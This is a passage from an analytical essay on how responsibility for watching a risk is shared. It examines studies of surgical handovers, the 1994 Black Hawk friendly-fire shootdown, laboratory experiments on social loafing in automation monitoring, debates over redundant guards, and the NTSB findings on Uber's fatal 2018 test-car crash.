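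The two groups were very different, so the researchers reweighted them. For each patient they estimated p, the probability of a handover given factors such as age, illnesses, and the type and length of surgery. A patient who had a handover then counted 1/p times, and one who did not counted 1/(1 − p) times. For example, a patient who had a handover despite a 2 percent probability would count as 50 patients. This weighting balances the two groups only on the factors used to estimate p.

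Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) report the HandiCAP trial in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*. At 12 German centres, they randomly assigned patients with serious existing illness either to have a handover during surgery or to keep the same anaesthetist.

| | Ontario cohort, after adjustment | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a handover | 5,941 of 313,066 | 908 of 1,817 assigned to one |
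| Death, readmission or serious complication within 30 days | 35.9% with a handover, 29.1% without | 30% with a handover, 33% without |
| Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 6.8 more (4.5 to 9.1 more) | 2.5 fewer (6.8 fewer to 1.9 more) |
| Death within 30 days | 3.9% with a handover, 2.7% without | 2.1% with a handover, 3.4% without |

If the Ontario result were causal, one more patient would be harmed for every 15 handovers. HandiCAP's sample size is not a good explanation for the difference between the two results, because the upper limit of its interval is 1.9 percentage points of extra harm, well below the lowest figure compatible with the Ontario data. The trial doesn't rule out a smaller harm, up to about one patient in 50.

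### Why the two studies may disagree

In the Ontario data, operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for those without one, and 42 percent were urgent, compared with 27 percent. If a patient starts to bleed mid-afternoon, the operation may overrun, so that the anaesthetist's shift ends and a colleague takes over. If the patient later dies of the bleeding, the records show a handover followed by a death, even though the bleeding began before the handover. Jones and colleagues adjusted for urgency and the length of the operation, but the billing data did not record when the handover took place or how the operation was going at the time.

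Their list of complications makes this explanation more plausible. After adjustment, patients with a handover were more than twice as likely to bleed or to need an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and nearly twice as likely to have a surgical wound reopen. These problems depend at least as much on the surgery as on anything one anaesthetist forgot to tell another. Random assignment removes this difficulty because patients who are going to bleed are equally likely to be in either group.

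Selection can also make handoffs look safer. Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department*, studied 21,136 emergency visits in Québec City that ended in admission, about half of which included a handoff between emergency doctors. Before adjustment, 7.8 percent of patients with a handoff died, compared with 9.4 percent of those without. The sickest patients tend to see a specialist within hours and leave the emergency department before the shift changes, so they are less likely to be handed off. After adjustment, the risk of death was 11 percent higher with a handoff, with an interval from 6 percent lower to 30 percent higher. Adadja and colleagues conclude that hospitals should work on other things, which seems too confident when the interval includes a 30 percent increase.

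More cohorts of the same kind will not resolve the question. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, pooled HandiCAP with 13 retrospective cohorts and found a 44 percent higher risk of death or complications after a handover. But pooling does not remove a weakness that all 13 cohorts share. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, and the pooled figure is higher than most of the studies' own main results. One of the 13, *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, identifies the length of surgery as a likely explanation for the higher risk, since long operations bring both more handoffs and more complications. Another, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, found more deaths after handovers in heart surgery, again in Ontario.

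The handovers themselves also differed. Anaesthetists in ordinary practice may leave because they are ill, exhausted or due somewhere else. In HandiCAP, handovers happened because patients had been assigned to them, and the trial excluded nights and weekends. Its lead researcher, Melanie Meersch-Dini, raised this exclusion in a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, and asked whether handovers might do harm at hours when fatigue and stress are worse. HandiCAP is good evidence about planned daytime handovers but weak evidence about hurried ones at night.

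None of the German centres used a standard handover protocol, so the result can't be due to I-PASS. The researchers told the anaesthetists what information to pass on, but not how, which may have made the handovers a little better than usual.

Staffing is the most interesting difference for the question of who holds the duty. In Germany, each operating theatre has its own anaesthetist, and a supervising anaesthetist is responsible for three or four theatres at once. According to the ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care, the supervisor in HandiCAP knew which patients were in the trial, but the anaesthetist in the room did not. When the anaesthetist in the room changed, the supervisor probably stayed in most cases. In Ontario, one physician typically looks after one patient directly, and a complete handover replaces that physician. So the German trial may have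 tested what happens when the person watching the patient changes but the supervisor stays, while the Ontario study may have tested what happens when the person responsible changes. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for any of the disagreement between the two studies.

Jones and colleagues suggested limiting complete handovers. A related editorial called this simplistic and supported standardising handovers instead, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Association between handover of anesthesia care and adverse postoperative outcomes*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site. The HandiCAP results support the editorial's position, at least in the daytime. There is little reason to keep a tired anaesthetist in the room just to avoid a handover that seems to do no great harm.

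### The duty that comes with the rota

Hospitals have shown that training can change what doctors tell each other during handoffs, and that the change can last at least 18 months. The training probably also prevents some errors. The I-PASS trials varied the information that doctors pass on, but not the responsibility that goes with it.

The trials could leave responsibility unchanged because the rota already assigned it. On Maya's ward, the night doctor is meant to watch her, does watch her, and can treat her or call someone senior. The duty passes at a known hour, in a conversation where both doctors know it is passing. None of these studies compared that arrangement with another, such as keeping the day doctor responsible by phone or splitting the night's patients between two doctors. HandiCAP varied whether a patient's anaesthetist changed, but not who ought to be responsible.

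A handoff to the wrong person can also satisfy every item in I-PASS. A night doctor with no authority to change Maya's treatment could repeat the plan perfectly, and an observer checking for the five items would find nothing missing.

At the furniture shop, the engineer's successor would have learned about the reviews from an action list that included "read the refund decisions on Fridays". But the engineer would first have had to see her habit as a job to pass on. That is easier on a ward, where every patient is listed by name. Her successor could still have asked whose job the reviews were, since nobody had ever assigned them to the engineer.

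## Shared monitoring in the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and in laboratory experiments

On a hospital ward at night, the rota shows which doctor is responsible for each patient. Other workplaces assign several people to watch the same thing, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The EU's AI law calls for two people to confirm some face-recognition matches, and Uber had two operators in each test car before cutting back to one. On 14 April 1994, a whole crew in a control aircraft was monitoring the sky over northern Iraq when two American fighters shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people on board.

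### The shootdown

After the Gulf War of 1991, an international force kept Iraqi aircraft out of Iraq north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds there. The force's aircraft flew under the control of an AWACS, a large radar plane whose crew tracks the aircraft in its area and talks to pilots by radio. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, and Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents* both describe the morning of the shootdown.

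The pilots of two Army Black Hawk helicopters radioed the AWACS crew as they entered the no-fly zone. They landed at Zakhu, just inside it, and half an hour later reported that they were leaving for Irbil, much deeper in the zone. As the helicopters flew into the mountains, their radar signal faded, and the letter H that marked them on the AWACS crew's screens disappeared.

About an hour after the helicopters entered the zone, two Air Force F-15s arrived to check it for hostile aircraft. Nobody had told the pilots that friendly helicopters were already there. Within minutes the lead pilot picked up a low, slow-moving object on his radar and reported it to the AWACS. A controller answered that he had no contact at that location. When the pilot reported it again, a controller said that he had a signal there too, but did not say that it might be friendly.

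The fighters' electronic identification system failed to identify the helicopters, for reasons nobody has fully explained. Each pilot then flew past once, probably too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and told the AWACS he was about to engage. No one on the AWACS objected, and each fighter fired one missile.

### Who could have been responsible for the helicopters

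At least eight people on the AWACS had jobs that might have included keeping the helicopters safe. In the last column, the reasons for the surveillance officer, the mission crew commander and the instructors are inferences from their jobs. The other reasons come from the investigations.

| Person | Job | Why the helicopters could seem to be someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| En route controller | Aircraft flying to and from the zone | They had left for a destination inside the zone |
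| No-fly-zone controller | The force's aircraft inside the zone | Nobody had handed them over to him, and they were on another radio frequency |
| Surveillance officer | Unidentified aircraft | The helicopters were friendly |
| Senior director | Supervising the controllers | Their marker had lost its signal, so he assumed they had landed |
| Mission crew commander | The whole AWACS mission | He had a senior director and a surveillance officer to follow individual aircraft |
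| Airborne command element | Combat operations, with power to call off the fighters | He expected the pilots to ask him before they attacked |
| Two instructors | Advising a newly arrived crew | The new crew was doing the controlling |

The instructors were there because the crew was working together for the first time that day. One was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read a book and napped.

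In *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book about the shootdown, US Army officer Scott Snook attributes the crew's silence partly to diffusion of responsibility. He argues that the extra people on board looked like a safeguard, but no one took responsibility for the helicopters because everyone shared it. He uses the term "fallacy of social redundancy" for the belief that more people make monitoring safer.

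Some of the evidence fits this well. When the H came loose from its track, the surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. After the shootdown, the surveillance staff said their area was south of the 36th parallel and the controllers handled everything north of it. The controllers said surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported the controllers.

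But people can leave a danger to somebody else only if they have noticed it. In an opinion reprinted by GAO, the president of the accident board wrote that four crew members had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the fighters' contacts. He found no evidence that any of them had noticed it. They may have stayed silent because each was relying on the others, or because none of them connected the fighters' target with the helicopters. Their accounts can't settle this, since several of them faced possible criminal charges when they testified.

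The officer serving as airborne command element had the clearest authority to stop the attack, but he knew too little to do so in time. A week earlier, another officer in the same post had ordered two F-15s away from an Iraqi aircraft, and had to repeat the order because the pilots at first ignored it. On 14 April the command element knew about the interception and wondered whether it was an Iraqi trap. He testified that he had no idea the pilots would fire so quickly. The rules required them to report an unidentified aircraft to him, but they had not done so.

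The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the senior director. He argued that he was not responsible because his screen had not shown the helicopters as friendly, and the court acquitted him. The Air Force later barred three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years, and both fighter pilots from flying duties for three years.

### Practical drift

Snook calls the longer history behind the shootdown *practical drift*, in which local habits slowly move away from written procedure. These habits usually save time and do no harm. Because the units seldom depend on one another, nobody notices that their habits no longer match. When the units do have to depend on one another, each assumes that the others are still following the original rules.

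The missing handoff is his clearest example. When an aircraft entered the no-fly zone, the en route controller was supposed to pass it to the no-fly-zone controller. Helicopters usually went only as far as the edge of the zone and soon came back, so AWACS crews left them with the en route controller to avoid two handoffs in a short time. This worked until two helicopters went to Irbil. The pilots had told the en route controller the code name of their destination, but he didn't know what it meant and didn't look it up. He thought they were still near the edge of the zone.

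Calling this drift may make the written rules sound better than they were. Leveson and colleagues point out that no one had ever set a handoff procedure for helicopters. The crews were adapting rules meant for planes, and some of their apparent departures from procedure were attempts to manage without a helicopter procedure.

Snook blames the missing handoff on a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues also dispute this, saying that crews didn't hand over helicopters even when the two sat together. They seem to be right about the formal handoff, though a controller might still have mentioned the helicopters to a neighbour.

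The commander of the whole force believed that the AWACS was tracking the helicopters well, partly because he often flew on the helicopters himself. He was also an F-16 pilot. He had seen the helicopters' flight times in the F-16 squadron's daily briefings and assumed that every squadron received them. The head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15s did not fly that low, and their squadron leader hadn't asked for the flight times.

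Practical drift is different from responsibility drift, the hypothesis that the duty to watch moves to whoever is nearest. Practical drift concerns how people do a job, and it can leave a duty with no one as easily as move it to someone else. In the shootdown, no one held the duty to watch the helicopters. The en route controller kept them because he was already in radio contact with them, which resembles responsibility drift, but he wasn't following them closely, and nothing suggests he thought it was his job to protect them far inside the zone.

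### What two watchers should catch

One accident cannot show whether sharing a watch makes people less careful, or how much that matters. A simple calculation gives a standard for judging experiments. Suppose that a person working alone catches a fault with probability p. Two people whose lapses are unrelated both miss it with probability (1 − p)², so the probability that at least one of them catches it is

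1 − (1 − p)²

If p is 0.80, the pair catches 0.96 of faults and misses one in 25, where a single watcher would miss one in five.

Now suppose that sharing the job makes each of them less careful, so that each catches only q. The second person adds nothing once 1 − (1 − q)² has fallen to p, which happens when

q = 1 − √(1 − p)

For p = 0.80 this is about 0.55, so each watcher would have to become almost a third less effective before the pair was no better than one person. When watchers are better, a smaller drop removes the pair's advantage, because a single person already catches nearly everything. The drop is 24 percent if p is 0.90 and 9 percent if p is 0.99.

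The calculation assumes that one watcher's misses have nothing to do with the other's. In practice, two people who look at the same screen will miss whatever the screen doesn't show. Suppose that 10 percent of faults are invisible to both, and that each still catches 80 percent of the total. Each must then be catching eight-ninths of the visible faults, and the pair catches

0.90 × [1 − (1/9)²] ≈ 0.89

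instead of 0.96. A hundred watchers could not get above 0.90. If the shared blind spot is 20 percent, the second person is useless even if both work as hard as they can.

A shared blind spot also means that less loafing is enough to cancel the gain from adding a second watcher. If 10 percent of faults are invisible to both watchers, the gain disappears once each one's detection rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The AWACS crew had a blind spot like this for much of the morning because they all depended on signals that the mountains kept blocking.

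### The Berlin experiments

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have tested shared monitoring with a simulated chemical plant. Each participant sits at a computer and does three jobs at once. They calculate how much of each chemical to order, change the coolant in two tanks, and monitor an automatic system that controls a series of reaction chambers.

The system displays a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. A participant can check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal two raw readings, or do nothing, in which case it passes after five seconds. Checking takes time away from the participant's other two jobs. Participants know that the system is reliable but not perfect, so they are constantly tempted to let its diagnoses pass unchecked.

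Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, randomly assigned 46 people to three groups. One group worked alone. Another was told that a crewmate would monitor the same system in parallel. The third was also told about a crewmate, but expected feedback on their individual monitoring afterwards. People told only about the crewmate checked the system significantly less than the other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

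This is good evidence of social loafing, but two less careful people might still catch more than one careful person. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), therefore counted what the partners checked between them. They gave 36 people, nearly all of them students, 144 diagnoses to monitor over 48 minutes. Those with a partner were told that only the team's result would count.

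| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person working with a partner | 85 |
| The two partners together | 125 |

Pairs covered 125 diagnoses and people working alone covered 112, so the second person added about 13. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and their lapses had been unrelated, a pair would have covered about 137, and the second person would have added about 25. On these figures, loafing removed about half of the benefit of a second person. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit, and the difference between 112 and 125 was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion.

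More worryingly, people with a partner checked slightly less as the 48-minute session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. Pairs were clearly ahead for the first eight minutes, but their advantage almost vanished after that, and a real work shift lasts far longer than the session did.

The automatic system never failed in this experiment, so the count measures how often people checked, not how many faults they would have caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) covers two further experiments in which the system failed. People who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and together they did better than one person.

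A 25 percent loss would not usually be enough to cancel the benefit. If the partners' lapses were unrelated, the loss would cancel it only where a person working alone caught about 89 percent of failures or more. If both partners were bound to miss the same 10 percent of failures, that threshold would fall to 80 percent. The partners may therefore have tended to miss the same failures, perhaps because some were harder to spot or came when everyone was busy with the coolant. Chance may also have contributed to the result.

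The feedback result is the most useful one for anyone who has to organise monitoring. The experimenters kept the partner, the screen and the task the same, and changed only whether people expected someone to look at their individual results. This was enough to restore the advantage of having a second watcher.

### A partner who has already checked

In the chemical plant, both partners watched at the same time. Many organisations instead have one person check another's finished work, as when an engineer approves code that a colleague has already reviewed. In a 2022 experiment, Cymek and Manzey had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

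*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), from the same university, describes this result and reports an experiment in which the first checker was a robot. Participants searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the participant moved with the mouse, so the computer could record exactly where each person looked. Half of the participants worked alone. The other half saw boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already marked the defects, and had to correct its mistakes.

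The robot marked defects perfectly for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working with the robot found 3.3. The analysis covers 42 people, and the result is fairly fragile. It is significant at the usual threshold only with a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

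The two groups searched almost the same area of each board and took the same time. They rated their effort similarly, and both said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that people with a robot partner kept looking but took in less of what they saw. If so, a supervisor who tracked how long each board was open would not have noticed the problem.

This may not have been social loafing. People working alone came across about 24 unmarked defects in every 80 boards, while people with the robot had seen none before the last quarter. Anyone who searches for something for an hour without finding it may become worse at spotting it, with or without a partner. The experiment can't separate this effect from a feeling that the robot would catch the defects.

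The robot was still worth having, because it and a human together found many more defects than a person working alone. People alone found about 80 percent of the defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96, and a somewhat inattentive human raised the total to about 94, or 98 percent, assuming that the human left the robot's correct marks in place. But the human caught fewer of the robot's rare mistakes than someone relying on that check would expect.

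### Crews, software aids and accountability

American researchers had already studied pairs in a simulated cockpit, with software that announced when something needed attention. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, first describes an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had this software. The software failed to announce six events that were plainly visible on the instruments. Students with the software missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those who said the software let them offload responsibility made more errors.

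Even so, students with the software responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Both the robot and the software helped overall, but each made people worse at noticing what it had missed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found that adding a second person did not reduce either of two kinds of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions from the software, even though their instruments contradicted it. Telling participants that they must verify the software's instructions did not help much. Training them about these specific errors reduced the number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

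Both members of each pair had to monitor the instruments, but only the "pilot" could press the buttons to correct a fault, and the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. As Cymek and colleagues note, nobody measured how closely each person was monitoring, so the result could come from loafing, the extra work or poor communication between the two.

The same group tried to reduce such errors by making people accountable. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that this helped among people who saw themselves as accountable. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made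 fewer errors.

This may mean that feeling accountable makes pilots careful, but it could equally mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues looked for the pattern only after the experiment, so it isn't enough to tell which is true. The Berlin feedback experiments are better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned who expected feedback. The instructions may also have had little effect on the pilots because airline pilots already expect to answer for what they do.

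*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that a person who assumes nothing is wrong because a system is silent, without checking evidence within easy reach, is plausibly negligent. That seems fair when someone knowingly leaves the work to a partner, but harsher for the participants in Berlin who searched the whole board, believed they were trying hard and still missed the scratch.

### What a short laboratory task leaves out

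Most of the participants in these experiments were students who had never done the job, and they watched for 48 to 90 minutes. Missing a fault did no real harm. In the 2016 experiment, a partition separated the partners, and the experimenters told them not to talk. This makes loafing easier to measure, but it also stops partners from asking each other whether a reading looks odd, which is one of the main ways real colleagues help.

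It is hard to say whether these conditions exaggerate loafing. Having nothing at stake probably makes people lazier than they would be in a real control room, but knowing that they are being studied probably makes them more careful. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the Berlin researchers expect larger losses of motivation on long, routine shifts with little feedback. That is plausible and fits the downward trend over 48 minutes, but they say it still needs to be tested with skilled workers in real workplaces.

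The experiments are also a limited test of Snook's explanation because every participant knew exactly what to monitor and that a partner was monitoring the same thing, whereas the AWACS crew disagreed about whose job it was to track the helicopters. Loafing may have made each crew member a little less alert and could help explain the two instructors' absence. But no laboratory result shows that it caused the silence, and confusion over who had the job would have been enough to cause it.

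### Sagan on adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a plant less secure. First, a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, and each new guard is one more person who might be working for the attackers. Second, guards may shirk because they expect others to do the job. Third, people who feel well protected may take more risks.

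In his model of shirking, which works like the calculation for two watchers, one guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the outcome depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount for each extra guard. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 percent of what it was, the result is very different.

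| Guards | Chance of stopping an attack, subtracting 15 points | Chance of stopping an attack, multiplying by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards provide no protection because each is completely ineffective. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, since people experienced in guarding dangerous sites still employ many guards. In his version, extra guards soon stop helping much, but it takes a great many to do real harm.

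Bunn also gives reasons why each guard might become more effective in a larger force. Guards at some American plants had said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stay if they had enough colleagues to have a chance of winning. A larger force can also keep two people present wherever a lone traitor could cause a disaster. Bunn does not claim to know which effects are stronger, and suggests measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear plants already hold.

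Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system using Sagan's assumptions and found support for two of his three reasons. The simulation shows what would happen if guards behaved as Sagan assumes, but not whether they do. Sagan's argument establishes that nobody can calculate the value of an extra watcher by treating people like spare pumps, but not that the extra watcher is usually harmful. None of the Berlin pairs did significantly worse than one person working alone.

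### Separate tasks and individual feedback

*Lean back or lean in?* summarises earlier research on social loafing, which found that people reduce their effort most when nobody can tell who contributed what and when everyone's contribution is the same. This suggests giving each watcher a different task or making each person's results visible.

One way to give two watchers separate tasks is to divide the faults between them. If each catches 80 percent of their own half, together they catch 80 percent of all the faults. This removes loafing, because each half has only one watcher, but it also removes the second chance to catch a fault. The pair does better than one person only if the lighter workload makes them more careful. The AWACS crew had divided its work in roughly this way, by area and by type of aircraft, and it lost track of the helicopters where those responsibilities met.

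Alternatively, both people could check for the same faults by different methods. At the furniture shop, one person could read a sample of the refund agent's refusals while another phoned customers whose claims it had turned down. Each would have a distinct job, and they would be less likely to miss the same faults. A customer with a broken chair can explain what is wrong even if the product code in the file looks valid.

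Individual feedback has the best experimental support, but it is harder to arrange outside a laboratory. The Berlin researchers knew when the automatic system had failed because they had programmed the failures. A company that uses an AI system often doesn't know how many errors there were, so it can't calculate what share each reviewer caught. It could add a few refusals that it knows to be wrong to each week's reviews and record who spots them. Counting how many files each reviewer opened would be easier, but it wouldn't show how well they checked them, and the people who worked with the robot would have scored very well on that measure.

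## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 test-car crash

A camera in each of Uber's self-driving cars recorded the test driver, so Uber could easily have given its drivers the individual feedback that helped in the Berlin experiments. Supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

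### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, worked from the car's data, camera footage and phone records. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo running Uber's driving software, was traveling at about 44 mph on a dry road with working streetlights.

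| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to "other", meaning unknown | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
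| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and holds back the brakes | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control when the wheel turns | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. Yet Uber knew that people jaywalk and had trained its operators for it, using motorised dummies to imitate jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones.

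Uber had also limited what the software could do in an emergency, defined mainly as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road. The software would delay braking for one second, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. It would then brake hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

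By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before it hit her, and at the hardest braking the police measured there, it could have stopped in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if the car had braked then, it would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

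The software held back the brakes for one second, which was in effect a handoff to Vasquez, but it gave her no signal when that second began. It alerted her only when the second ended, a fifth of a second before impact.

### From two operators to one

When Vasquez started the job in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person in the driver's seat would ideally call out cyclists, pedestrians and signs, and the person in the passenger seat would confirm on a laptop that the software had detected them. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General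 Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

The passenger's main job was to take notes, so Uber may not have thought of the change as removing a safeguard. The NTSB thinks the passenger was a safeguard, since a second person can spot hazards and reminds the driver to pay attention. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague beside them. One of them, Flavio Beltran, had designed the poster in the Tempe garage warning operators not to use their phones. The other, Adam Caplinger, took his picture at a red light on his first day alone. Managers then showed him video in which he was still typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing.

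A second operator might also have missed Herzberg, since the Berlin experiments found that people who share a monitoring task tend to relax. But a person in the next seat would probably have noticed the driver streaming a television show for 40 minutes.

Uber's other check on its operators was the cabin video. Managers spot-checked it infrequently, usually after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings. On the night of the crash, she was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On her previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. If she drove like that on other nights, a few minutes of video would have shown it. One supervisor told Wired that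 the company didn't check on drivers in real time because it didn't want them to feel spied on.

Uber had a practical reason for each of these decisions: radar interference, false alarms, and a tablet that was easier to use. Together, the decisions left Vasquez as the only protection against a collision that the software recognised too late. The self-driving unit had no safety division to notice this, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to bring back the second operator.

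Uber deliberately moved to one operator and told her what the job was, so this was not responsibility drift. However, her share of the work of preventing a crash also grew through engineering decisions that were not about her job.

### Automation complacency

People pay less attention to a system that usually works, a tendency called *automation complacency*. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. In a test programme, each improvement in the software therefore makes the person supervising the car less likely to catch the next mistake. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and on her last trip the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds.

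Google had run into the same problem in 2013, when it let employees try self-driving cars on their commutes and told them to watch the road. Wired reports that the employees typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google stopped the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that needed no human supervision.

The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also accused Uber of complacency. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that the company had removed the second person partly because everything was going so well.

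It is less clear how much of Vasquez's behaviour complacency explains. She put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before she left the garage, so her attention did not simply fade during a dull drive. The NTSB calls her 26.5-second look deliberate and a failure to do her main task, but it calls her distraction overall a typical effect of complacency. These descriptions are compatible, because dozens of uneventful trips could have made her choice to put a show on feel safe.

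### Findings and charges

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time.

The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their complacency. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. Arizona's Department of Transportation had not overseen automated vehicle testing adequately. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, the state still did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator on board. The NTSB also criticised the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration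 (NHTSA), for letting companies choose whether to submit safety reports and for not evaluating the reports it received.

Visual Expert, a human factors website, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor's lapse as the probable cause. This seems too strong, because a lapse can be predictable and still cause a crash, and the NTSB listed Uber's failure to plan for it as a contributing factor. The ranking still matters, because newspapers and lawyers quote a probable cause more readily than contributing factors. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

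The legal outcomes were much more lopsided than the NTSB's findings. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. In a March 2019 letter, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The case against Vasquez went back to the first office, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted only her, for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison.

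In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", to watch the road (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyer replied that a crash had been a matter of time with one person in the car.

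### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish devised the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses it where people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC quotes her. Her idea predates the crash, since she posted a version of the paper in 2016.

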